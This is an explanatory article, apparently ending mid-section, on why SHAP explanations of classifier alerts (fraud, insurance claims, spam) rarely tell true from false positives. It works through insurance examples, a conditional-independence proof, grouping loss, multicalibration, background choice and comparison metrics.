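# Why SHAP and similar explanations do not separate true from false positives, and whether a second model can

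## What does a SHAP explanation say about a flagged case?

Banks, insurers, email providers and hospitals use classifiers to pick a few cases out of a large stream, such as payments on stolen cards, inflated insurance claims, spam messages or scans that show a tumour. A classifier is a model that learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new case a score, which people usually read as the probability that the case is positive (fraudulent, spam or diseased). Whoever runs the model sets a threshold, and any case that scores above it becomes an alert. In fraud work, an investigator then opens the alert and decides whether the case is fraudulent.

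A score alone gives the investigator little information, so many systems add an explanation. The usual choice for tabular data is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature of the case, such as the amount paid or the age of the account, a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. This number is called an attribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, as the de facto standard of explainable AI (XAI) for tabular data. The review screen in its experiments with fraud analysts shows the score, a bar chart of the attributions and a few reasons in words. How much such a chart can help depends on what the attributions measure and how many of the alerts are wrong.

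### Why most alerts can be wrong

An alert is a true positive if the case is fraud and a false positive if it is legitimate. A case below the alert threshold is a false negative if it is fraud and a true negative if it is legitimate. Precision is the share of alerts that are true positives, TP / (TP + FP), and recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags, TP / (TP + FN). *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) treats recall as especially important because a missed fraud can have serious consequences, which is a reason to set the threshold low and accept more false positives.

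Fraud is also rare. A public dataset of European card payments from September 2013, which *Credit Card Fraud Detection in e-Commerce* (2018) analyses, holds 284,807 transactions, and only 492 of them, or 0.172%, are fraudulent. Take 100,000 transactions at about that rate, with 170 frauds among them, and a model that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

| | Fraud | Legitimate | Total |
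|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 136 | 998 | 1,134 |
| No alert | 34 | 98,832 | 98,866 |
| Total | 170 | 99,830 | 100,000 |

The precision is 136 / 1,134, or 12%. About seven in eight alerts are false, although the model classifies 99% of all transactions correctly. A model that never flags anything would classify 99.8% correctly. Most alerts are false because legitimate transactions far outnumber frauds, so wrongly flagging 1% of the 99,830 legitimate transactions produces many more alerts than catching 80% of the 170 frauds. To raise precision to one half while still catching the same 136 frauds, the share of legitimate transactions wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1% to under 0.14%.

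The same error rates give higher precision where fraud is more common. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) uses card data in which 3.49% of transactions are fraudulent. On that data, a model with 80% recall that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate transactions would have a precision of 74%. Precision depends on the cases a model scores as well as on the model itself, so a figure from one dataset does not carry over to another.

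### Sharing out a score

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit changes when that employee joins each possible group of the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule, with features in place of employees and the model's output in place of the profit.

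In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, $S$ a group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ the output to expect from the model when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. With three features, this probability is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes over all orders of arrival.

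*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which a model puts a patient's risk at 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20, and a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above it. If the fever is considered first, it raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, since half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, and the cough then adds the other 40. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. SHAP averages the two orders, giving each symptom 30 points. Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people online to split the 60 points as they saw fit, and the even split was the most common answer.

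The rule has more behind it than intuition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, list four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two features that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

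For SHAP the first condition means that the attributions add up to the gap between the case's score and the average score:

$$\text{score}=\text{average score}+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_d.$$

Calculating SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for models of any kind, estimates the values by sampling groups and fitting a weighted regression to the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls collections of decision trees the most popular non-linear models in use. For these models, TreeSHAP, from the 2018 paper with the fever example, calculates exact values quickly. It explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

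### What it means to remove a feature

Most models need a value in every column, so a feature can't be left out the way an employee can stay at home. This means $v(S)$ has no obvious meaning until someone decides what values to use for the features outside $S$. The Shapley value is unique only after that decision.

Chen and colleagues compare three ways to fill in the missing feature values. The simplest is to use one fixed set of baseline values, such as zeros or averages, but the choice is somewhat arbitrary and strongly affects the result. The marginal (or interventional) approach keeps the known features of the case, copies the missing ones from a real case in a background dataset, runs the model on the combination, and averages the outputs over all the background cases. The conditional approach draws the missing values only from cases that resemble this one in its known features.

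When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional approaches give different answers. The hybrid cases used in the marginal approach can be ones that would never occur, such as a very heavy person with a very low body mass index. The conditional approach avoids this, but it gives credit to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model for which body mass index received high conditional attributions, even though the model had no access to it, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then approximated them by treating the features as independent. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) report in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the marginal version is now the common one and is the one in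 the Python package shap. TreeSHAP has both marginal and conditional versions, so two tools labeled SHAP can disagree about the same alert without either having a bug.

The background data also set the average from which the explanation starts. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different background defines a different set of correct Shapley values, so the variation is not estimation error. Psychoula and colleagues explained a single card transaction twice, once with only normal transactions as background and once with only fraudulent ones. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for logistic regression, naive Bayes and single decision trees, but were more sensitive to the change for random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks, which are all common in fraud detection. Psychoula and colleagues found no obvious reference point for fraud comparable to the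 all-black picture that can be used for images.

The other common local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few features to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear approximation will be faithful, though the user can measure how good the fit is. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights are rules of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the score. On the card data, LIME took about 5 seconds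 to explain one output of a gradient boosting model, while a SHAP method that works for any model took 120 seconds with 600 background cases. But Psychoula and colleagues saw large gaps between LIME's approximation and the model's actual output, which they attributed to the many categorical columns. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places both LIME and SHAP among 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by simulating its removal from the model.

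### One insurance claim by hand

Suppose an insurer scores claims with a model that has three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = −4 + 2.5 × (new provider) + 2 × (high billing rate) + 0 × (specialist clinic)

The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud. A score $z$ converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of zero means a 50% chance of fraud. One claim in five comes from a new provider and one in ten has a high billing rate, so the average score is −4 + 2.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = −3.3.

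For a linear model the long Shapley formula shrinks to a short one, which Chen and colleagues give as the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its average, $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. A claim with a new provider and a high billing rate comes out like this:

| | Weight | Value | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New provider | 2.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| High billing rate | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
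| Specialist clinic | 0 | either | any | 0 |

The sum is −3.3 + 2.0 + 1.8 + 0 = 0.5, which matches the model's direct output (−4 + 2.5 + 2) and converts to a probability of 0.62. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 formula for linear models starts from the model's constant, here −4, but that gives the right total only when the features are centred on zero, so this example starts from −3.3 instead.

The attribution of 2.0 is smaller than the weight of 2.5 because it measures the difference from the average claim. A claim from an established provider gets −0.5 for the same feature. If the insurer used only claims from new providers as background, with the same share of high billing rates, the average score would rise to −1.3. The attribution for having a new provider would then drop to zero, because every background claim would have one too, even though the model and the claim's score would not change.

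The zero for the specialist clinic depends on the marginal approach. If specialist clinics have high billing rates more often than other providers, knowing that a claim comes from one raises the expected score. Conditional SHAP would then give the clinic part of the credit, even though the model doesn't use clinic type.

SHAP values also depend on the scale used. On the log-odds scale, being a new provider adds 2.0 whether it comes first or second. On the probability scale, the order changes how much it adds. If the two features occur independently, the average probability is 7%, and being a new provider adds 16 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if the high billing rate is already known. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 28 points, and the high billing rate's is 27.

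This model is easy to explain because it is additive, meaning each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. Günther and colleagues show that in such models, the difference between two SHAP values for a feature is exactly the change in score from changing that feature alone. This does not always hold in complex models. In one of their examples, from a model of heart disease, the SHAP values for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. But when they raised that patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell, because the SHAP values of other features can change with age too. They also warn against treating SHAP values as facts about how the features relate to the outcome in the real world. A 2.0 for "new provider" describes a contribution to this model's score, and the insurer would need other evidence to conclude that new providers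 cheat.

If the alert threshold is a probability of 0.5, only claims with both features, which score 0.62, become alerts. A new provider with an ordinary billing rate scores −1.5, or 18%, and an established provider with a high one scores −2, or 12%. If the score is calibrated, about 62 of every hundred alerts are fraudulent, and so true positives, and the other 38 are false positives. All hundred have the same attributions of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.

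## Why do true and false positives get similar explanations?

Zitouni, Postema and colleagues (2022) studied a fraud detection model for a Dutch health insurer. *Explainable AI in fraud detection*, their briefing note from the consultancy Milliman, argues that SHAP does not directly help investigators find false positives. SHAP explains why the model classified a claim as positive, whether or not the claim is fraudulent, so "the explanations are likely to be similar". The same features can raise the predicted probability of fraud from average to high for both a legitimate claim and a fraudulent one. As a remedy, the note proposes training a second model on the alerts alone.

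The note gives no measurements, so its argument can only be judged on its logic. It is right that an explanation never includes a judgment of whether the alert is correct. Whether an explanation can still help separate true positives from false ones depends on how good the scores are.

### What goes into an attribution

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey express an attribution as a function of the model and the case, calculated relative to a reference, which for SHAP is the background data. The true outcome of the case is not an input. The model learned from past outcomes, but if an investigator later proves that a claim is fraudulent, rerunning SHAP will give the same numbers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" This question is the same for true and false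 positives, since it only compares the case's score, f(x), with the average score, E(f(x)).

People easily mistake an explanation of the model's score for an explanation of the outcome. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, although these methods explain only the model. They then simulated data with known, simple linear effects. The explanations typically did not match those effects, often not even in sign. One reason is that a SHAP value also depends on how far a feature's value is above or below its average. In the insurance example, this gives an established provider a negative attribution even though the feature's weight is positive.

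### What selection does to the attributions

Every alert has a score above the threshold, and its SHAP values add up to its score minus the average score. The SHAP values of every alert therefore add up to at least the threshold minus the average. In the insurance example, the threshold is 0 in log-odds and the average is −3.3, so each alert's SHAP values add up to 3.3 or more, whether or not the claim is fraudulent. Across all claims, these sums average zero.

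Selection can also narrow the range of individual attributions. Among all claims, the attribution for a new provider is 2.0 for one claim in five and −0.5 for the rest. Among alerts it is always 2.0, because no claim reaches the threshold without that feature. This is an extreme case because only two features count in that model and an alert needs both. A model with fifty features can produce one alert because of the amount and another because of the time of day, so its alerts all reach the same minimum total, but their individual attributions are only partly alike.

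When the features are identical, the pattern is identical too. The worked claim is an example: if the score is calibrated, 62 fraudulent and 38 legitimate claims in every hundred share its explanation. No better explanation method would help here, because there is no difference between the claims for it to display. The model is not even making a mistake about the 38, since 62% is the right probability for a claim with those features. To tell the two groups apart, an investigator needs something that is not in the features, such as a phone call to the patient. (If the software estimates SHAP values by sampling, the bars for identical claims can differ, but only by chance.)

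### When the explanation adds nothing to the score

Most alerts are not exact copies of each other, so the case of identical claims does not cover them. A more general result needs one assumption about the scores.

Let $X$ be the features of a case and $Y$ its outcome, with 1 for fraud. Let $S$ be the score and $\Phi$ the explanation, calculated exactly and with fixed background data. Finally, let $Q=P(Y=1\mid X)$ be the true probability of fraud for that combination of features. Both $S$ and $\Phi$ depend only on $X$. Suppose the score equals the true probability for every combination of features, so that $S=Q$. Then

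$$P(Y=1\mid S,\Phi)=\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S,\Phi]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid S,\Phi]=S.$$

The first equality averages the true probability over all the feature combinations that share this score and this explanation. The second replaces $Q$ with $S$, which we assumed are equal, and the last holds because the expected value of a known number is that number. The result does not depend on $\Phi$, so alerts with the same score have the same chance of fraud whatever their explanations. This means the outcome and the explanation are conditionally independent given the score. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes the true probability as a "sufficient" classifier, meaning that it keeps all the information the data contain about the outcome.

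The proof also works if we assume only that cases with the same score have the same true probability. For example, if every case with a score of 0.8 has a true probability of 0.5, the score is badly calibrated, but the formula gives 0.5 for all of them and the explanation still adds no information.

Even under this assumption, the explanations of true and false positives can differ on average. If 100 alerts have a score of 0.6 and another 100 have a score of 0.9, they contain 150 true positives (60 + 90) and 50 false positives (40 + 10). The alerts with the higher score make up 60% of the true positives but only 20% of the false positives. The attributions for each alert will therefore sum to more, on average, among the true positives, but the investigator could already see that difference from the score.

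The proof also covers only the information in the features, so it does not rule out that an explanation could help investigators find evidence elsewhere. Zitouni and colleagues note that investigators have the claim itself and other records, such as historical data. An investigator who sees that "new provider" raised the score might check the register and find that an old clinic has changed its name. The investigator would resolve the case using the register entry, but the explanation gave them a reason to look for it.

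### Scores that are right only on average

Few real models meet the assumption. People usually check calibration, which is a weaker condition. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) defines it as $P(Y=1\mid f(X)=p)=p$, which means, for example, that 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 are positive. A calibrated model can still be useless. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns every case the average rate of positives. This model is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives each case its true probability.

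Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated cancer model that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of the group have cancer, as they should, but one subgroup could consist entirely of cancer patients while in another only 20% have the disease. The score is too low for one subgroup and too high for the other, and the errors cancel out. They measure this with the grouping loss, which for squared error is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same score:

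$$GL(p)=\mathrm{Var}[\,Q\mid S=p\,].$$

If the two subgroups are equally large, each lies 0.4 away from the average of 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance of the outcome at that score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A better model could therefore remove two thirds of the variance, and the remaining 0.08 is irreducible with these features. For the 100 identical insurance claims, the variance is also about 0.24 (0.62 × 0.38), but all of it is irreducible. The scores are almost the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the features can separate many of the true positives from the false ones or none of them.

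An explanation may pick up such a difference between subgroups. Suppose the insurer adds a feature for home visits, also with a weight of 2.5. One claim in five is for a home visit, never from a new provider, which raises the average score to −2.8. A claim can now reach a score of 0.62 in two ways, and suppose the investigators find these results for 100 such alerts:

| Features present | Alerts | Frauds | Precision | New provider | Home visit | High billing rate |
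|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New provider, high billing rate | 50 | 22 | 44% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Home visit, high billing rate | 50 | 40 | 80% | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The last three columns are the SHAP values. Overall, 62 of the 100 alerts are frauds, so the score is right on average. But the explanations here contain information that the score lacks, because they differ between a group with 44% precision and one with 80%. An additive model can be right on average but wrong for each group when a high billing rate is a stronger sign of fraud for home visits than for new providers, because the model adds the same 2 points in both cases.

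It carries that information only because the model uses the features that separate the groups. The original model gives clinic type a weight of zero. Suppose 50 of the 100 alerts come from specialist clinics and have 44% precision, while the other 50 have 80%. Marginal SHAP gives clinic type a zero in every case, so the 100 explanations are again identical, even though the features could separate the groups. Conditional SHAP gives the groups different bars, but the difference is misleading. If high billing rates are more common at specialist clinics, coming from one gets a positive attribution. An investigator would naturally read that as another reason for suspicion, although alerts from specialist clinics are more often false in this example.

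Each group in the table has one bar of 2.0 and one of 1.8, so the bars do not show which group is more likely to involve fraud either. Only the column of frauds, which comes from finished investigations, shows that the home visits deserve more attention.

### Finding the subgroups

The grouping loss is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe the true probability of a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a lower bound can be estimated. Their method divides cases with the same score into regions by their features and compares the share of positives in each region. The variance between regions can't exceed the grouping loss because it leaves out the differences within each region. In their illustration, cases with a score of 0.7 split into one region where the share is 0.6 and another where it is 0.8. If the regions are the same size, the grouping loss is at least 0.01.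 The score bands used to group cases must be narrow. In a band from 0.5 to 1, regions will differ simply because their scores differ, and the method has to subtract this effect.

An insurer could define the regions by grouping past alerts with similar SHAP values. *Explainable AI for Trees* clustered people this way and found groups whose members had a similar risk of death for similar reasons. The insurer could then compare precision between clusters for alerts with the same score. If precision is the same in every cluster, the explanations probably add little, at least at the level of those clusters.

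Multicalibration turns this check into a requirement on the model. Tax and colleagues write it as

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(X)\,g(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\bigr|\le \alpha\,\tau_h$$

for every group $h$ and every score interval $g$. Both functions are 1 for cases inside and 0 for cases outside, so the left side is the gap between outcome and score over the cases that belong to the group and score in the interval. The tolerance $\alpha$ is zero for a perfectly multicalibrated model, and $\tau_h$ is a scale for the group. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is everyone.

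The MCGrad algorithm doesn't need a list of groups. It trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outcome from the features and the existing score. Because the trees can split on both, they find regions where the score is too high or too low, and the algorithm corrects it there. It repeats this with the corrected score until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

The results suggest that deployed scores often leave information in the features unused. Meta runs MCGrad on hundreds of production models. Across more than 120 models on one of its platforms, MCGrad improved the log loss for 88.7% and the area under the precision-recall curve for 76.7%. The log loss can improve merely because the average calibration gets better, but the precision-recall curve depends only on how the model ranks the cases, which applying one increasing formula to all the scores would not change. The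 76.7% is therefore the better evidence that cases with similar scores differed in ways the features could reveal, although it is only the share of models that improved, not the size of the improvement. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language models, notably when the data differed from the training data.

How much such differences matter depends on the decision. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that the best rule based on the score alone is to recalibrate it and compare it with a threshold set by the costs of each kind of error. This rule treats all cases with the same score alike, so changing the threshold cannot repair the grouping loss, but a rule that also uses the features can. In the table above, with a threshold of 0.5, the claims from new providers have a true rate of 44% and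 should not have become alerts. If the two rates had been 58% and 66%, both groups would have stayed above the threshold and the decision would have been the same for every claim.

### Comparing an alert with other alerts

If true and false positives both look suspicious next to the average claim, as Milliman argues, an insurer could instead explain each alert by comparing it with past alerts.

Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that, under the marginal approach, a case's attributions are the average of its attributions against each background case separately. A SHAP explanation therefore always compares a case with particular other cases, and they recommend choosing those cases to suit the question. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) list the common choices in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*: the whole training set, the cases with the opposite label, and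 the cases for which the model makes the opposite prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, they prefer similar applicants whom the model would accept, because someone who wants to know why they were turned down would learn little from a comparison with customers in a very different position.

The choice of background can change an explanation a great deal. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained the prediction for one loan applicant who had defaulted although the prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when the applicant was compared with all applicants, or with only those who repaid. Income mattered less when the comparison was with only those who defaulted, while the number of late payments and the use of credit lines became more important. The attribution for credit lines also changed sign. The first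 two explanations were similar because most applicants repay. The same should be true of fraud, where legitimate cases make up nearly all of any background drawn from the whole stream.

In the original insurance model, a background of past alerts would make every attribution zero, because all alerts share the two features that affect the score. In the version with home visits, the attribution for the high billing rate drops to zero because all the alerts share it. A new provider's claim gets +1.25 for being from a new provider and −1.25 for not being a home visit, and a home visit gets the reverse. These attributions show more clearly how the two groups differ, but they still don't show which group contains more fraud.

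The insurer could narrow the background further to the 38 past false positives, 28 of them from new providers and 10 from home visits. The bars then become ±0.66 for a new provider's claim and ±1.84 for a home visit. Home visits get larger bars because they are less common among past false positives, and in this example they are also more often fraudulent. That information comes from the past outcomes the insurer used to choose the background. The outcome of the current case still does not affect the bars. If the score already equals the true probability for every combination of features, the proof above applies to any fixed background, so these bars add no information beyond the score either.

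Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, tried something close to this on simulated payments. They subtracted the average SHAP values of similar transactions from those of the transaction in question, which gives the same result as changing the background if the model is additive. They asked a language model why one payment with a score of 0.93 differed from similar ones. When it was free to choose the comparison payments, it picked ones that scored 0.93 on average and named the amount as the strongest signal. When the comparison payments had to differ in score by at least 0.2, their average score was 0.38. The amount raised the score of those payments too, and the main differences were the customer's average spending over the past day and week. Dou and Cao conclude that the choice of references "changes the question being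 answered". Neither version used fraud labels, so both explained differences between scores. The study did not test whether analysts find the result useful.

### Explaining the error instead of the score

SHAP can divide up any number that a model's output produces, including the size of its error. A common measure is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For the worked claim with its score of 0.62, the loss is 0.474 if the claim is fraudulent and 0.974 if it is legitimate. If new providers and high billing rates occur independently, SHAP divides these losses as follows:

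| | New provider | High billing rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is fraudulent | −1.561 | −1.344 | −2.905 |
| The claim is legitimate | +0.439 | +0.456 | +0.895 |

The totals are relative to the average loss when the features come from the background claims and the outcome stays fixed. Both features reduce the loss if the claim is fraudulent and increase it if the claim is legitimate, so two claims with identical ordinary explanations get bars with opposite signs. The rows differ by exactly 2.0 and 1.8, the ordinary SHAP values, because for the same score, the log loss of a legitimate claim minus that of a fraudulent one equals the score in log-odds.

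This separates true from false positives perfectly, but only because the calculation uses the true outcome. Nobody knows which row applies before the investigation. An insurer could weight the two rows by the probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, but the result would again depend only on the features, the model and the background.

Loss attribution is useful afterwards for finding where a model goes wrong. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of data to predict how long hospital procedures take, then simulated its use over the following three years. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall loss, but the loss attribution for one of the rooms changed sharply when it began. The method also exposed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary misconfiguration of the medical records that affected the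 general anaesthesia feature. An insurer could do the same with closed alerts to see which features tend to come with false positives.

### Odd-looking explanations

A strange explanation, such as one whose longest bar belongs to a feature that seems to have little to do with fraud, gives an investigator only weak evidence that the alert is a false positive. Explanations can look strange for reasons unrelated to whether the alert is right.

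One reason is that an attribution may follow what stands out in a case instead of what is informative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image models to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each did, and in a third there were no watermarks. Models trained on the first version learned to use the clue. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark almost regardless of what the model had learned. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the importance given to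 that area, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or noise in training.

This finding comes from images and may not carry over in full to tables, where exact marginal SHAP gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use. But the formula for linear models produces a milder form of the problem. A feature with a weight of only 0.1 gets an attribution of 2.0 when its value is 20 units above average, which is as much as being a new provider gets in the worked claim. An unusual value can therefore give a minor feature a long bar in both true and false positives.

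A feature can also be unrelated to the outcome and still belong in the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two features, a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1=s+d$, and the disturbance alone, $x_2=d$. (The title's "false-positive" refers to wrongly highlighted features, not to alerts.) The model recovers the signal by subtracting, $s=x_1-x_2$, so it needs $x_2$ even though $x_2$ by itself is unrelated to the outcome. In payments, $x_1$ might be what a customer spent this week and $x_2$ what the customer normally spends. Normal spending may not predict fraud by itself, but a model that detects unusual spending needs it. An investigator who sees a long bar for normal spending in the explanation could dismiss a correct alert.

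How natural an explanation looks also depends on the kind of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between the SHAP values of models that gave the same classification. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5, mostly when one model was based on trees and the other was linear. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, while trees can let the effect of one feature depend on another, so they divide credit among the features differently. Some of the disagreement may arise because the models agreed on the class but not necessarily on the exact score. Still, two models that flag the same case are either both right or both wrong,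 so if one explanation looks sensible and the other looks odd, the oddness can't reliably show whether the flag is a true or false positive.

SHAP can even give different explanations for the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports two runs on one rejected loan application, with the same trained model and the same confident prediction. The top three features in one run were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The runs differed because the software estimates SHAP values from random samples, here with 100 background cases, a number the official SHAP tutorials commonly use. TreeSHAP avoids this variation for tree models when the background is fixed, but an investigator whose tool relies on sampling may see an odd explanation that would disappear on the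 next run.

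## How similar are the explanations when they are measured?

Explanations can help separate true from false positives with the same score only if the score is wrong for some subgroups. Three studies compare the SHAP values of true and false positives. Their results seem to conflict, but each study measured something different, and the result can depend on the measure. The two kinds of alert looked almost the same in card payments but very different in spam messages. In a study of four financial and census datasets, SHAP values helped in some tests but not in others.

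### Ways to compare two explanations

In the insurance model with home visits, two alerts can have the same score of 0.62 for different reasons. The SHAP values for new provider, home visit and high billing rate are 2.0, −0.5 and 1.8 for one alert and −0.5, 2.0 and 1.8 for the other. Five measures give very different results for this pair:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Share of the total, ignoring signs, that the top two features hold | 88% for both |
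| Jaccard overlap | Features on both top-two lists, divided by features on either | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Order of the features by size | −1 |
| Cosine similarity | Relative sizes and signs of all the attributions | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How each alert's positive attributions divide among the features | 0.53 |

By concentration the two alerts are identical, and by rank correlation they are exact opposites.

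Researchers often use these measures for other purposes. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* uses the Jaccard overlap of the top ten SHAP features to check that a network intrusion detector relies on the same features each time it is trained. The average overlap was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.81 on another. *ExLightNet*, also on intrusion detection, uses rank correlation to check that compressing a model preserves its feature ranking, and reports a correlation of 0.97. Rank correlation depends on how many unimportant features the list includes. In the insurance example, it rises from −1 to 0.2 when clinic type, which gets zero in both alerts, is added to the list.

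The formulas for the last two measures appear in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025), which considers an attacker who uses SHAP values to guess whether a case was in the training data:

$$\text{sim}(\phi,\phi')=\frac{\phi\cdot\phi'}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|},\qquad JSD(P\|Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\|M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if one list of attributions is a scaled copy of the other, and −1 if it is a scaled copy with all the signs reversed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares shares that add up to 1, so the attributions must be converted to shares first. In the first alert, new provider has 53% of the positive attribution and high billing rate has 47%. In the second, home visit has 53%. $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the log ratios between two sets of shares. With logarithms to base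 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap.

The difference between a true and a false positive should also be compared with the difference between two true positives, which can be just as large. In the insurance example, 22 of the 62 frauds come from new providers and 40 from home visits, so two frauds often have different explanations. Averaging the explanations within each group hides these differences. The average explanations of the frauds and the 38 false positives have a cosine similarity of 0.81, although the individual alerts are of two very different types.

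AUROC is closer to what an investigator needs. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen true positive ranks above a randomly chosen false positive, with ties counting half. Ranking the home visits first gives an AUROC of 0.69. The score is 0.62 for every alert, so ranking by score gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. This comparison is essential because an investigator already has the score.

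### Concentration in card payments

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* is a 2026 manuscript submitted to PeerJ Computer Science, which is still inviting reviewers. It reports results for four classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of gradient boosting) trained on the public European card data, which contains 492 frauds. Each threshold was set on validation data so that the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of legitimate payments. On the test data, the models caught 79% to 83% of the frauds. Logistic regression had the highest precision, at 0.19, so at least four in five alerts from every model were false.

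In the study, the top three features of each alert contributed an average of about 54% of its total absolute SHAP value for true positives and 55% for false positives. The manuscript concludes that the attribution patterns of false positives "can closely resemble those for true fraud" and that investigators should not rely on explanations alone to sort alerts.

The advice may be sound, but this measurement is weak support for it. Concentration measures how much of an explanation the longest bars account for, not which features those bars represent. The top three features could be different for true and false positives and still account for 54% and 55% of the explanation. In the insurance pair above, the figure is 88% for both alerts, although one is a new provider's claim and the other a home visit. Concentration also does not reflect whether an attribution raises or lowers the score. The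 result does rule out treating an alert as doubtful because its explanation is spread over many features.

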